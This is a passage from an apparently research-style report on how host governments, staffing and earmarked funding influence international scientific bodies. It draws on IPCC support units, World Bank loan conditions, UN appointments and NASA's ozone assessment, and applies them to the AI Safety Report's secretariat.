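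Crippa and Bayer describe the experiment as heavily underpowered, with too few people to detect a small effect reliably. They would have needed about 400 respondents. The experiment is still informative about large effects. The uncertainty range for the main estimate is roughly −0.15 to +0.05, though the range is itself rough because it rests on only six passages. For a team with a third of its members from one country, the real comments suggest a bias of 0.20 in favour of that country's government, which is far outside this range. If individual authors do favour their own governments, the bias should have been larger in the experiment, where each respondent decided alone.

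### Whether the career explanation survives

Crippa and Bayer give two reasons why authors might behave differently in real life, both of which they acknowledge thinking of after seeing the results. Real authors can check a comment against a report of more than 1,000 pages, and they can use the report to justify a change, whereas the respondents had a single passage. Several respondents raised this point themselves, and it could well explain their caution. It explains less well why they were no more generous to their own government than to others, since they lacked the full report in both cases.

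The other reason is that real authors decide as a team, so nobody can trace a decision to one person, whereas a respondent who answered alone may have wanted to appear impartial. But the survey was anonymous, so favouritism would have harmed only respondents' self-image, if anything.

The secrecy of team decisions is also a problem for the career explanation. If governments cannot find out which author accepted a comment, they cannot reward that author with an appointment, and Crippa and Bayer recognise that the IPCC does not tell them. Authors could then benefit only indirectly, through more money for their own field. The survey asked how plausible it was that authors accept comments in order to "seed their personal research agendas" into reports. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average answer was 1.35, which is closer to "rather implausible" than to neutral, though respondents may not want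 to admit to such a motive. Almost half said they had felt, or heard others describe, a conflict between promoting one's own research and protecting the integrity of the report.

The project's explanation has also changed. An earlier conference summary, Bayer and Crippa's *The Politics of Personal Ties in International Climate Science*, reported the same pattern in the comments but attributed it to authors and officials having studied or worked in the same places. Either explanation may be right, but if the pattern fits acquaintance, careers and expertise equally well, we cannot tell from it which of them is the cause.

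Crippa and Bayer reason that if governments put direct pressure on authors, it should work best on government employees. This reasoning is directly relevant to a secretariat staffed by civil servants. They found no statistically significant effect among authors outside universities and research institutes, a group that includes ministry officials, and concluded that direct pressure is not the cause. However, the estimate for this group is 0.005, close to the 0.007 for academics, and far less precise, so the data are compatible with government employees favouring their own governments as much as academics do.

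In the experiment, the 19 respondents from this group were about 0.19 less likely to accept a comment from their own government than one from abroad. Crippa and Bayer suggest that they were overcorrecting to avoid suspicion of bias. The group is too small to establish that, but an official on loan to an international body may be biased against their employer as well as for it.

The association in the real comments is credible, then, but career incentives are only one of several possible reasons for it.

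### Why the comments cannot reveal a host's advantage

The comments do not test the effect of hosting, even though Britain housed the support unit for the working group that wrote the 2022 mitigation report. If the unit's staff had made sure that authors took every British comment seriously, British comments would have done better on all passages. The country effect would have absorbed that whole advantage, leaving the estimate of *b* unchanged.

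A high raw success rate for Britain would be weak evidence that hosting the support unit helped it. Britain also had 19 authors on the report, second only to the 23 from the United States, and its officials were writing in their own language. Either of these could also have helped. Success rates vary widely for reasons other than hosting: Australia got 43 per cent of its comments accepted without hosting the unit, and Belgium and St Lucia had high rates with few authors or none.

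The comments also came too late to show who had set the agenda. Governments saw the draft summary long after they had approved the report's outline, and the authors had already written the chapters, so a comment could change a sentence or remove a figure but could not add a chapter.

The comments do show which subjects governments try hardest to influence. In *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, Bayer and Crippa (2025) found that governments comment more when national interests are at stake and concentrate on passages that could affect important domestic industries. This was true of oil producers and of countries that eat a lot of beef, use land in carbon-intensive ways or are especially vulnerable to climate change. According to il manifesto, Brazil tried to stop the IPCC from directly linking meat consumption to global warming. A host with similar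 motives would press hard on a few subjects and leave most of a report alone, so a study that averaged over all topics could easily miss its influence.

### Staff who anticipate what a government wants

Research on the World Bank bears more directly on agendas, because the Bank's staff decide which reforms to ask of a borrowing country. Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, studied the reforms that governments had to carry out before the Bank would release certain loans between 2005 and 2018. They measured a country's closeness to the United States mainly by how similarly the two voted in the UN General Assembly. As in the IPCC study, they used country fixed effects to compare each country with itself over time.

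Countries faced more conditions when their votes were further from those of the United States. Moving from the closest voting record in the data to the most distant raised the number of conditions by about 30 per cent and the number of policy areas they covered by about 60 per cent. The range of policy areas resembles an agenda more than the number of conditions does, and the evidence for an effect on it is also firmer. The result for policy areas remained statistically significant when Clark and Dolan dropped loans with missing data or allowed for differences between individual years, but the result for the number of conditions did not.

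Clark and Dolan found no sign of the most obvious explanation, a bargain in which a country votes with the United States and American officials get the Bank to ask less of it. Temporary members of the UN Security Council, whose votes are especially valuable, did not face fewer conditions, and neither did countries with a seat on the Bank's board. American aid, another measure of closeness to the United States, made no clear difference. The officials Clark and Dolan interviewed could not remember anyone asking for a loan's conditions to be weakened, and they were surprised by the main finding.

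Clark and Dolan conclude that the staff adjust the conditions themselves, so an official could truthfully say that the American government had not interfered. The data fit two explanations. Staff may do it deliberately to please the Bank's largest funder, which is the principal-agent argument about money and employment. Or they may do it without realising it, because they see borrowers much as American officials do, which is closer to the argument that staff act on their professional outlook.

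These findings do not show whether staff nationality affected the Bank's loans, because Clark and Dolan did not compare loans designed by Americans with loans designed by others. US citizens made up a quarter of the Bank's staff between 2006 and 2015, and the next largest group, Indians, made up 6 per cent. But throughout the period, the United States was also the Bank's largest shareholder, the site of its headquarters and the country from which its president traditionally comes. Because none of this changed, the study cannot separate the influence of staff from that of money or location.

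Comparing individual staff members would raise other problems. In *Individuals in Institutions*, Clark, Dolan and Hanson (2025) argue that managers at the World Bank and IMF try to assign their best people to the most important member states, to win those states' cooperation. If so, differences between two people's loans may reflect who assigned those people and why. Citizenship can also be a poor guide to outlook, because many of the Bank's economists, whatever their nationality, have postgraduate degrees from North American universities.

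American influence over the World Bank has varied over time even though its headquarters stayed in Washington. Fleck and Kilby, in *World Bank Independence* (2001, revised in 2005), examined lending to 110 countries from 1968 to 2002 and found significant American influence that differed between presidential administrations. Kersting and Kilby, in *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?* (2016), revisited four earlier studies and found that the evidence of American influence came from years of divided government, when the president's opponents controlled at least part of Congress. They argue that presidents with less control over America's own aid budget make more use of the Bank.

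That explanation involves deliberate action by the White House, whereas Clark and Dolan describe staff who act without being asked. Both could be true, since a president might intervene over the amount of lending and leave the details of loans to staff. The opportunity to influence lending from Washington was much the same every year, but governments used it to different degrees, which implies that opportunity alone is not enough for a host to influence a body.

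### Who gets the jobs, and who follows them

Governments compete hard for senior posts at the UN, which suggests that they expect their nationals to be useful there. Some countries win far more posts than others relative to their population. Between 1950 and 2007, Sweden had about 0.1 per cent of the world's population but held 4.3 per cent of the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat. China, with far more people than any Western country, held about 1 per cent. Countries with more embassies also tend to hold more posts, and an extra percentage point of the world's embassies is associated with about 0.6 or 0.7 of a percentage point more of the senior posts.

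The UN General Assembly has tried to stop countries from treating such posts as their own, with a general rule that nobody should succeed a person of the same nationality in a senior job. Yet countries have kept the top jobs in several departments since 2007, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*.

A country's share of posts is evidence of its influence over appointments, but it does not show that its nationals change what the organisation does. The Nordic countries may hold a large share of posts partly because other governments trust their officials to be impartial.

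Leaders seem to affect whom an organisation hires. Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, the number of professional staff from a country grew about 4 percentage points a year faster when one of its nationals was the head or deputy head. Over five years, that difference would add roughly 20 per cent. Support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, showed no such effect. The effect weakened after 2010 among rich countries.

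This makes the choice of chair more important, because a leader may bring in colleagues. Part of the AI Safety Report's secretariat, for example, works at the chair's institute in Montréal. If the UN pattern applies, a host that chooses a foreign chair gives up some influence over recruitment, even if it pays most of the staff.

### Money with a purpose attached

Governments fund international bodies in two main ways. Core funding goes into a common pool, and the member governments decide together how to spend it. Earmarked funding goes to a purpose the donor chooses, such as a theme, a region or a single project, and often comes with separate reporting requirements. It has grown rapidly since the 1990s.

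Earmarking gives a donor direct control over part of an agenda. If a government pays an organisation to report on AI in hospitals, it will get that report. This direct effect is clear without statistical analysis, but the effect on the organisation's whole agenda is less certain. Its managers may have been planning some work on hospitals anyway, and can now spend their core funds on schools instead. The earmark would then have changed how topics were funded but left the list of topics much the same.

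How much donors' restrictions change an organisation's work therefore depends partly on how much unrestricted money it has. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked funding and the control-performance trade-off in international development organizations*, provide indirect evidence that the restrictions have an effect. They used data on the performance of 7,571 development projects approved between 1990 and 2020, studying first the World Bank and then the African, Asian and Caribbean development banks and a UN fund for agriculture. Earmarked funding made projects less cost-effective and lowered their performance across these organisations.

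If managers could easily work around the restrictions, the damage would probably have been smaller. But extra paperwork could also have caused the damage, without changing what the organisations worked on. Heinzel and colleagues measured how well projects performed, not which subjects the organisations chose, so their study is better evidence of the harm donor control does to performance than of how much control donors have.

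Funding and nationality are also hard to separate. In the 25 UN agencies, countries gave more voluntary money when one of their nationals was in charge, and they also gained more professional staff. Donors can sometimes supply people for the programmes they pay for. A study of only money or only staff could therefore attribute to one an effect of the other.

Britain's funding for the AI Safety Report works much like an earmark, since it pays for one report on a subject settled in advance. A development bank can respond to an earmark by moving other funds, but a secretariat that exists to produce one report has few other funds to move. Other governments accepted the subject at Bletchley, but they would find it hard to widen the scope later unless Britain agreed or somebody else paid.

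### Whether the address matters

Governments sometimes place an agency far from the capital to make it more independent of ministers, on the theory that officials who seldom meet politicians will be less influenced by them. Egeberg and Trondal (2010), in *Agencification and Location*, tested this with a large survey of officials in Norwegian government agencies. They found that an agency's location made relatively little difference to its autonomy, its influence or its coordination with other institutions. In two large surveys from 2006 and 2016, distance from the capital also had only a weak association with autonomy, and the political importance of an agency's work mattered much more.

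This is evidence against the idea that working near a government is enough to bring officials under its influence. However, the officials were describing their own autonomy, and people do not always notice what influences them. All the agencies also belonged to one small country, so even the most distant ones answered to the same ministers as those in Oslo.

That second limit makes the finding more useful for thinking about a hosted assessment. When an agency moved out of Oslo, its employer and budget holder stayed the same, and apparently little changed except its address. Moving some of the AI Safety Report's British staff to Geneva might have equally little effect if the UK government still employed them. A transfer to an international organisation would also change their employer, so if the agenda then shifted, the new city would probably not be the main reason.

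Location may still matter for recruitment. In the UN's early years, its headquarters in New York made it hard to hire people from outside North America, and Americans held at least a fifth of the senior posts in the 1950s. The American share then fell steadily until about 1980, although the headquarters did not move. The location seems to have given the United States an early advantage that other countries could later reduce.

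### What a better test would need

All these studies have trouble measuring the effect of factors that never change. The World Bank has always been in Washington, and Britain housed the mitigation unit throughout the 2022 report. To isolate a host's effect, a researcher needs a body that keeps the same task while its host changes.

In one such case, Germany housed the support unit for the IPCC's 2014 mitigation report, and Britain housed it for the next one. If hosting helps, British comments should have become more successful between the two reports, and German ones less so, compared with those of countries that never hosted the unit. Researchers could make the same comparison for the topics each country wanted in the outline. But the working group's leaders changed along with the host, so these comparisons would not separate the staff's influence from that of the scientists in charge.

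The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) offers more cases, because national standards bodies run the secretariats of its technical committees, and a secretariat sometimes passes from one country to another. Researchers could compare the projects that a committee started before and after each handover. They would have to allow for the reasons for the handover, because a country may take on a secretariat just when its industry has become interested in the subject. But with many committees, they could at least check whether the new projects appeared before or only after the handover.

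### Which lever has the most support

Of the three factors, ties between a government and the people who do the work have the strongest statistical support, and location has the least. Such ties are the only factor for which researchers have measured a difference in the text of an actual scientific assessment, and the World Bank results suggest that staff can serve a government's interests without instructions. The support is still moderate at best, because the IPCC experiment did not reproduce the effect and nobody has shown that national ties change which topics an assessment covers. Earmarked money could shape the agenda most directly, because the donor names the topic, but the best evidence measures its effect on performance, not on the agenda.

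Any influence the host has on the AI Safety Report is therefore more likely to come from who selects and employs the staff than from the fact that many of them work in London.

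## Fieldwork and records from the climate panel's national support units

Statistics can detect a host's influence, but learning what the host's staff do requires interviewing them and watching them work. The IPCC is the best place to try this, because individual governments have always paid for the teams that put its reports together.

*Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC* (Hughes 2024) draws on 12 years of fieldwork by the political scientist Hannah Hughes, including 41 interviews, visits to support units at Stanford University and Imperial College London, and observation of meetings where governments negotiated over the reports. Hughes came across the units almost by accident in 2010, when she interviewed a scientist from one of them who had been scheduling the report, arranging meetings, helping the chair, writing part of the technical summary and checking the science.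 Earlier research on the IPCC had barely mentioned the units' staff.

### The five parts of the IPCC

Hughes divides the organisation into five parts:

- The panel consists of the member governments. It meets once or twice a year, decides which reports to produce, elects the scientific leaders and approves the outlines. About half the members regularly send anyone, and perhaps a quarter are actively involved.
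- The bureau consists of the elected scientists who oversee the work, 34 of them in the sixth round of reports. It includes two co-chairs for each of the three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and mitigation (reducing emissions). One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.
- The technical support units, one for each working group, have between five and fifteen staff.
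- The secretariat is a small office of UN employees in Geneva that organises meetings and handles money and the press.
- The authors write the chapters. The IPCC does not pay them.

The Geneva secretariat has a limited role in the reports. In about 2008 its head, Renate Christ, asked for two science officers and a larger part in work that cut across the three groups. According to *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority*, the governments' review group refused, on the grounds that the support units already provided the IPCC's scientific expertise. The refusal kept scientific work with staff whom individual countries paid, instead of moving some of it to staff who answered to all the governments.

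### What a unit does, and for whom

A support unit starts work soon after governments elect the bureau. The government of the developed-country co-chair pays for the unit, which is usually based in or near the co-chair's institution, such as a university or a national weather service.

The support unit's staff draw up the timetable and help prepare the meeting that scopes the report. When governments and other organisations nominate authors, the staff process the names and help identify candidates, but the working group's bureau members choose the authors. The staff teach the authors the IPCC's rules, act as their main contact and manage the review of the drafts. They edit the chapters into a consistent report and help the co-chairs prepare the summary for policymakers. They sit beside the co-chair when governments negotiate over the text, and then see the report through to publication.

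Much of this is clerical work, such as chasing late chapters, and is the same whoever pays the staff. Staff have more chance to affect the agenda when they suggest experts or edit text. Hughes concludes that the heads of the units have intellectual influence over the reports, but her evidence is about their position and expertise, not particular topics they added or removed.

The heads of the support units tend to be established scientists, since authors may put in less effort for someone whose scientific judgement they don't respect. They don't have to come from the host country's civil service. Pauline Midgley, who ran the Swiss-hosted unit in the fifth round, was an atmospheric chemist and had previously headed Germany's IPCC office.

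A unit is supposed to serve both co-chairs, but its staff mainly work for the one in their own building. They keep the developing-country co-chair informed and ask for comments. The co-chair in the building officially spends half their time on the IPCC and has a full-time team to turn their ideas into draft outlines, lists of experts and edited text. The other co-chair usually has another job too, but far less help. China, which has co-chaired the physical science group since the third round, addressed this by building up its own support staff within its weather service. This suggests that the advantage comes more from having staff than from being rich, although rich countries can more easily afford staff.

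The host government also benefits, because its officials talk to the unit regularly about budgets and administration and can ask how the report is going before they meet other governments. Officials from countries without a unit have to wait for the drafts or ask someone else.

### Which countries have hosted

Hughes lists the countries that housed the units in the first six rounds.

| Round and year completed | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
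|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | UK | Soviet Union and Australia | US |
| Second, 1995 | UK | US | Canada |
| Third, 2001 | UK | US | Netherlands |
| Fourth, 2007 | US | UK | Netherlands |
| Fifth, 2014 | Switzerland | US | Germany |
| Sixth, 2023 | France | Germany | UK |

Hughes counts eight hosts, or nine if the Soviet Union and Australia are counted separately. Hosting is highly concentrated. Britain and the United States each fill five of the eighteen places, and no developing country appears. Their combined share has fallen, from two of the three units in each of the first four rounds to one in each of the last two.

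Host governments also speak more often at meetings. Hughes counted 433 contributions from the floor at a 2010 meeting of the panel in South Korea, and ten countries made 276 of them. The United States spoke most often (50 times) and Switzerland came second (43). Both were hosting units at the time. Germany, the third host, spoke 24 times. But Saudi Arabia, which has never hosted a unit, spoke 33 times, the third-highest count, so a government with a strong interest in climate policy can speak often without hosting. The same interest may lead other governments both to host and to speak often. These figures come from one meeting and don't measure whether governments got what they wanted.

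Governments think the posts are worth having. *A New Assessment Cycle*, another chapter of Hughes's book, describes leaked cables about the 2008 bureau election in which American diplomats wrote that having a co-chair "significantly bolsters U.S. interests on climate change". They lobbied for the ecologist Christopher Field to co-chair the impacts group, and against an Iranian scientist sharing the post with him, partly because an Iranian partner might complicate American funding of the unit. Field won and shared the post with an Argentine. The cables show a prospective host trying to influence who led a report, but they are weak evidence about the report's contents, because diplomats lobbying for a post have good reason to say it matters.

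### Who decides the outline

The IPCC takes about 14 months after a bureau election to settle the outline of its next reports. The chair first sets out a vision for the round in a paper. The co-chairs and their support units, with advice from the rest of the bureau, then add a first draft of each outline, which insiders call a "straw man". This gives the host's staff an obvious opportunity to shape the agenda, because everyone else responds to what they write.

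A scoping meeting of up to a week follows. In the fifth round, 186 experts and government representatives attended. Governments and observer organisations nominated many of them, and the bureau and the units identified others. According to an interview that Hughes conducted in 2010, the fields and regions that the developed-country co-chair and the unit know best can be over-represented unless other bureau members object. In a review that year, the InterAcademy Council found the selection opaque to anyone who had not taken part.

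After the meeting, the co-chairs and units polish the outline, collect governments' comments and revise it. The panel then has to approve it line by line. Any delegation can object to a heading or a bullet point, and small groups meet separately to find wording that everyone can accept. Once governments have approved the outline, nobody can change its headings or bullet points without going back to them.

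They use this power. In the fifth round, when Germany hosted the mitigation unit, the draft chapter on national policies had separate bullet points for developed and developing countries. Switzerland objected that the line between the two was hard to draw. Saudi Arabia replied that the UN climate convention drew one. The approved version covers both groups in one point that refers to "development level and capacity". The chapter grew from 11 points to 15.

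In the sixth round the mitigation unit was in Britain. Governments renamed a chapter in the draft outline from "Mobilising finance" to "Investment and finance", and changed "successful case studies" to "case studies". China and Saudi Arabia asked for a mention of financial flows to developing countries. The European Union, Ireland and Germany opposed the request, but the approved outline has a separate point on investment needs and financial flows in developing countries. Germany was hosting the impacts unit at the time, but it could not keep the point out.

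Governments can also stop one another from removing material. During the fifth round, China proposed deleting a reference to black carbon, or soot, from the physical science outline. The United States, Britain, Austria and Canada objected, and the reference stayed.

These examples show that a draft from a host's unit is open to negotiation, but not how often such a draft survives unchanged, because Hughes chose examples that governments fought over. Governments are better at correcting what a draft contains than at noticing what it leaves out, so a host would have more influence by omitting a subject than by slanting its description.

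Governments also have unequal chances to object. A one-person delegation cannot attend two negotiating groups at once, and the smaller groups often work only in English. Meetings often overrun, and delegates from poorer countries have to leave to catch their flights, so approval by all governments can mean approval by only those that could afford to stay.

### How Britain used its leadership

Hughes did her interviews during the fifth and sixth rounds. *Modelling and the Nation* (Mahony and Hulme, 2016) covers the beginning of the system, using newly released archives and interviews to reconstruct how Britain set up its main climate research centre.

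In November 1988 John Houghton, the head of Britain's Met Office, went to the IPCC's first meeting in Geneva with David Fisk, the chief scientist at the Department of the Environment. With Fisk's support, Houghton agreed to chair the physical science group, and the department promised to pay for the staff he would need. Geoff Jenkins, a Met Office scientist who had just been on loan to the department, took charge of what became the first technical support unit.

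Four days after the meeting, Houghton sent Fisk a plan for a national climate programme that gave priority to computer modelling. He thought the study of past climates probably needed "little or no extra stimulation". The Met Office needed another funder because most of its money came from the Ministry of Defence, which had no interest in predicting the climate decades ahead. The environment department agreed to pay £5.7 million a year, and the Hadley Centre for Climate Prediction and Research opened in May 1990 with the IPCC support unit already inside it.

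Hosting gave the British government excellent access. Margaret Thatcher opened the centre in the same week that the IPCC was finalising its first report. Houghton, who probably knew the report better than most other prime ministers' advisers did, had already briefed her on the findings, and he also helped to write her speech.

The clearest effect, however, was on Britain's own research agenda. Climate modellers had usually doubled the carbon dioxide in a simulated atmosphere and waited for the temperature to settle. Officials wanted a *transient* simulation, which follows the climate as the gas builds up year by year, because they thought damage accumulating over time would persuade ministers more than a distant endpoint. They also wanted the results before governments negotiated a climate treaty in 1992. The Hadley Centre finished in time for a supplementary IPCC report that year. Mahony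 and Hulme add that the IPCC's needs also shaped the centre's priorities in later rounds.

Britain therefore got its own research into an IPCC report, but this is poor evidence that it steered the report. A laboratory at Princeton had already completed a transient simulation, so the subject would probably have come up anyway. Britain wanted prestige from the IPCC, which in this case depended on doing good science. One of the scientists interviewed said that Fisk had insisted from the start that the department should use another model if the Hadley Centre's was not the best.

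Hulme argues in *How the Hadley Centre came to be … 30 years ago* that the centre still tacitly serves Britain's national interests. It could do so without interfering in the IPCC. A host that funds research on a subject adds to the studies that later assessments have to review, so it can influence the agenda even if its staff treat every submission fairly. A country that funds research but hosts nothing can do the same. The UK AI Security Institute could affect the AI Safety Report in this way, because it researches AI risks as well as housing most of the secretariat.

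### Evidence of access, but not of changed topics

The accounts by Hughes and by Mahony and Hulme both document access in detail. They don't show that a host changed which topics the IPCC covered, because neither was designed to compare reports under different hosts.

Britain's role as host may help explain the prominence of climate models in the physical science reports. Hughes notes that models have long dominated these reports, both in the number of authors and in the space they get. Houghton led the physical science group for three rounds while Britain was investing heavily in models. But the United States and Germany also had major modelling centres, and many climate scientists everywhere regarded models as their most important tool. A researcher could check whether models lost space after the unit moved from Britain to the United States, Switzerland and then France; if they did not,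 Britain probably was not the cause.

Such a study could easily go wrong if it examined only one group's outline. In the sixth round, the outlines of all three groups, with units in France, Germany and Britain, referred to the global stocktake. The stocktake is a regular review of progress under the Paris Agreement, and all three groups were responding to that treaty. The physical science outline mentioned it for the first time, in its opening chapter. France hosted that group's unit and had also hosted the Paris summit, so anyone who read this outline alone might suspect French influence.

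The experts' disciplines have influenced the panel's reports more clearly than their nationalities have. After the first assessment, the IPCC's leaders turned the third working group towards economics, partly to recruit authors as eminent as those in the physical science group. The group's next report valued a life in rich countries at $1.5 million and one in developing countries at $150,000. Developing countries objected so strongly that governments had to hold an extra session to approve the report. Canada hosted the unit, but economists in many countries used such methods. This fits the theory that staff and experts shape an assessment through their professional training, although here the IPCC's scientific leaders, not the unit, chose the discipline.

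### When the United States withdrew its support

In early 2025 the United States abruptly stopped supporting the unit it hosted for the panel's mitigation group. Governments had elected Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist, to co-chair the group for the seventh round with Joy Jacqueline Pereira of Malaysia. The Biden administration had committed about $1.5 million to the unit, according to the news report *NASA cuts off international climate science support* (2025). Nine of the unit's ten staff were American, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*.

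On 14 February the new administration barred the staff from any IPCC work. NASA ended the unit's contract, and a spokesperson cited guidance to eliminate "non-essential consulting contracts". The administration also stopped officials from going to the panel's meeting in Hangzhou, China, later that month, and Calvin did not attend. *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025) describes this as the first American absence in the IPCC's history.

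Governments were about to approve the outlines of all three reports. The developed-country co-chair normally leads that session for her group with the unit's staff beside her, but the mitigation group had to manage without Calvin or her American staff.

Governments approved its outline anyway, with 15 chapters ranging from past emissions to the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Russia had warned against discussing national policies, but the outline includes a chapter on policies, governance and international cooperation. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said that the American absence had not disturbed "the basic way that the meeting operated". It was still one of the hardest meetings he could remember, mainly because governments disagreed about other things. The meeting overran by more than 30 hours, and many delegates from small islands and the poorest countries left before the final decisions.

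Experts had drafted the IPCC outlines at a scoping meeting in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024, while the unit was still working. If the United States had withdrawn six months earlier, the group might have had no proper draft to discuss.

### What the host could not take away

NASA later dismissed Calvin, but she remained co-chair because governments had elected her. In August 2025 Skea said he could see no way that she would leave the post, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work on Key Global Climate Reports*.

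American authors stayed too. The State Department cancelled the usual process for nominating them, so ten universities and the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, set up their own. The IPCC selected 46 Americans for the three main reports, more than from any other country and about as many as in the previous round. Charitable donors helped Americans writing a separate report on cities travel to meetings.

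It is less clear who took over the unit's work and costs. Part of the unit was already in Malaysia, funded by Norway, New Zealand and the United States, and the IPCC was advertising for a senior science officer when the Americans stopped work. Frank Jotzo, an Australian economist who had written for earlier mitigation reports, expected other rich countries to rescue the unit and thought its staff might move to those countries or to Malaysia. The group still had enough support to carry on. It had 222 scientists by August 2025, and its report was still in the IPCC's plans in late 2026.

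The episode shows that a host can stop a unit's work almost immediately, without asking any other government. The administration made no known attempt to change the report's outline, so the episode is not evidence that a host can steer the work. The administration may have expected other governments to block a change, or it may have had no interest in the report.

A funder that can stop the work could also influence its content if staff avoided subjects that might annoy it. The Kuala Lumpur meeting took place a month after Donald Trump's election victory, so the experts had reason to worry about American support. The outline that governments approved has no obvious gaps to suggest that the experts trimmed it to please him, but nobody knows what they would have written if they had felt sure of that support.

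Britain has a similar power to interrupt the AI Safety Report, although the staff at Mila in Montréal reduce the risk somewhat, as the Malaysian office did for the mitigation group. Britain's power to steer the report has fewer limits, because no assembly of governments has to approve the outline.

### How all governments together can stall the work

By late 2026, the need for approval by every government was delaying the IPCC more visibly than the loss of the American unit. Many governments wanted the three main reports in time for the global stocktake in 2028. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, wanted more time, and argued that a tight schedule would make it harder for scientists in developing countries to contribute.

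In October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a timetable. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four remaining options, which would put the mitigation report anywhere between September 2028 and July 2029. The meeting also ended without a budget for 2027. The United States had supplied about 30 per cent of governments' voluntary contributions since 1988, so its attitude mattered to the whole organisation, not just to one unit. IPCC scientists warned of a funding crunch in an open letter, according to *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026).

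Governments met again online in the first week of December and agreed on enough money for work to continue, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting explained that the budget was only partial and that governments had put off the timetable yet again. Other countries or charities can replace a host that withdraws from one unit, but they cannot replace the agreement of the governments that own the IPCC.

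## Case histories of ozone science, UNEP, the Global Partnership on AI and the AI summits

In the IPCC, member governments can rewrite anything that a host country's staff draft. Other international bodies have divided power between hosts and members differently. NASA, the US space agency, led an assessment of the ozone layer without needing an assembly of governments to approve its outline. Kenya houses the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), but the UN employs the staff. Canada and France paid for the expert centres of the Global Partnership on AI. A different government has written the programme of each AI summit. Four cases are too few for statistical analysis, but they help to separate the effects of housing a body, funding it and staffing it.

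### Ozone: an American assessment that other countries accepted

The ozone layer, roughly 15 to 50 kilometres up, blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. Several countries produced their own periodic assessments of the danger. Robert Watson, the British-born chemist who took over NASA's upper atmosphere research in 1980, said policymakers spent more time on the differences between these reports than on their common findings.

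Lambright (2005) explains in *NASA and the Environment* that NASA had its own reasons to study ozone. In 1973 a report it had commissioned found that the planned Space Shuttle would release chlorine, which was thought to destroy ozone. The Johnson Space Center suppressed the report until NASA headquarters overruled it. Congress gave NASA the main research programme in 1975 and in 1977 told it to report on the science every two years. By Watson's time NASA controlled about 70 per cent of federal money for ozone research, and its managers hoped the subject would lead to a much larger programme of observing the Earth from space.

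The host government, the United States, had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 and wanted other countries to follow. But the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, opposed further regulation and preferred to pay for basic research.

Watson turned NASA's report to Congress into an international assessment. In 1982 he persuaded two other American agencies and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN body, to co-sponsor it. One of the American agencies, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), had competed with NASA to run the research. Watson then held 30 workshops, and 150 scientists from 11 countries took part in 1983 and 1984. More international bodies and a West German government agency joined as sponsors. The assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, filled three volumes. The main projections in NASA's report of January 1986 were a global ozone loss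 of 5 to 8 per cent by the end of the twenty-first century and up to 14 per cent near the poles.

### Why the ozone assessment was believed

Watson designed the process partly to win over foreign governments. The political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Lambright quotes, found that he and his colleagues wanted to overcome the objection that "this is only American research". They invited some scientists who had little to contribute, hoping these scientists would stir up interest at home. Watson also shared the credit freely, and people came to call the report the NASA/WMO assessment, or even the WMO/NASA assessment.

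NASA's other international venture of 1982 lacked this groundwork and met resistance. The agency's head, James Beggs, told a UN conference that NASA would lead Project Habitat, a worldwide effort to study changes that affect whether people can live on Earth. Other countries and American agencies felt blindsided and suspected NASA of empire-building, and Beggs sent his staff to find supporters before going further. The two projects differed in size and cost, so the comparison is rough, but foreign partners were clearly unwilling to follow NASA just because it had the money and the satellites.

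The small size of the field also helped. In 1974 a US senator, Frank Moss, guessed that about a hundred people in the world worked on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere. Even if that number had doubled or tripled by 1984, Watson's workshops would have included a large share of them, leaving few qualified people to write a rival report. The AI field is now too large for anyone to gather a similar share of its researchers.

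According to Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the negotiations reached a turning point when a single international assessment replaced competing national ones. But other events were also pushing governments toward controls on CFCs. In March 1985 they had agreed in the Vienna Convention that ozone loss was a problem, though they set no limits on CFCs. In May a British team reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and NASA's satellite pictures of it soon appeared on television news. The hole alone probably did not persuade governments to control CFCs, which they agreed to do in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the hole did not fit the models of the time and might have had natural causes.

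### What NASA's leadership may have changed

The 1985 assessment covered the processes that control atmospheric ozone, which suited the expertise of its host, NASA. Later rounds had separate companion reports on health and environmental effects and on the technology and economics of replacing CFCs, according to NOAA. The narrower scope of 1985 is weak evidence that NASA tilted the agenda, because it also suited the dispute of the time, which was mostly about whether CFCs were destroying ozone at all.

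There is better evidence that American politics made scientists cautious. In 1981 Donald Heath, a NASA satellite researcher, told the US Environmental Protection Agency that his data showed a 1 per cent loss of ozone worldwide. Officials called this "mildly suggestive". Nobody ordered Heath to drop the result, and he still believed it, but he faced so much opposition that, in his words, "I sort of let it die".

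NASA's scientists also missed the Antarctic hole for a nonpolitical reason. They expected the gradual loss that the models predicted, so they took the very low satellite readings for instrument errors. Joseph Farman, who led the British team, wrote to NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to ask whether its scientists were seeing the same thing, and got no reply. A host's scientists can pass their assumptions on to an assessment, and inviting foreign scientists who rely on the same models and data will not necessarily correct those assumptions.

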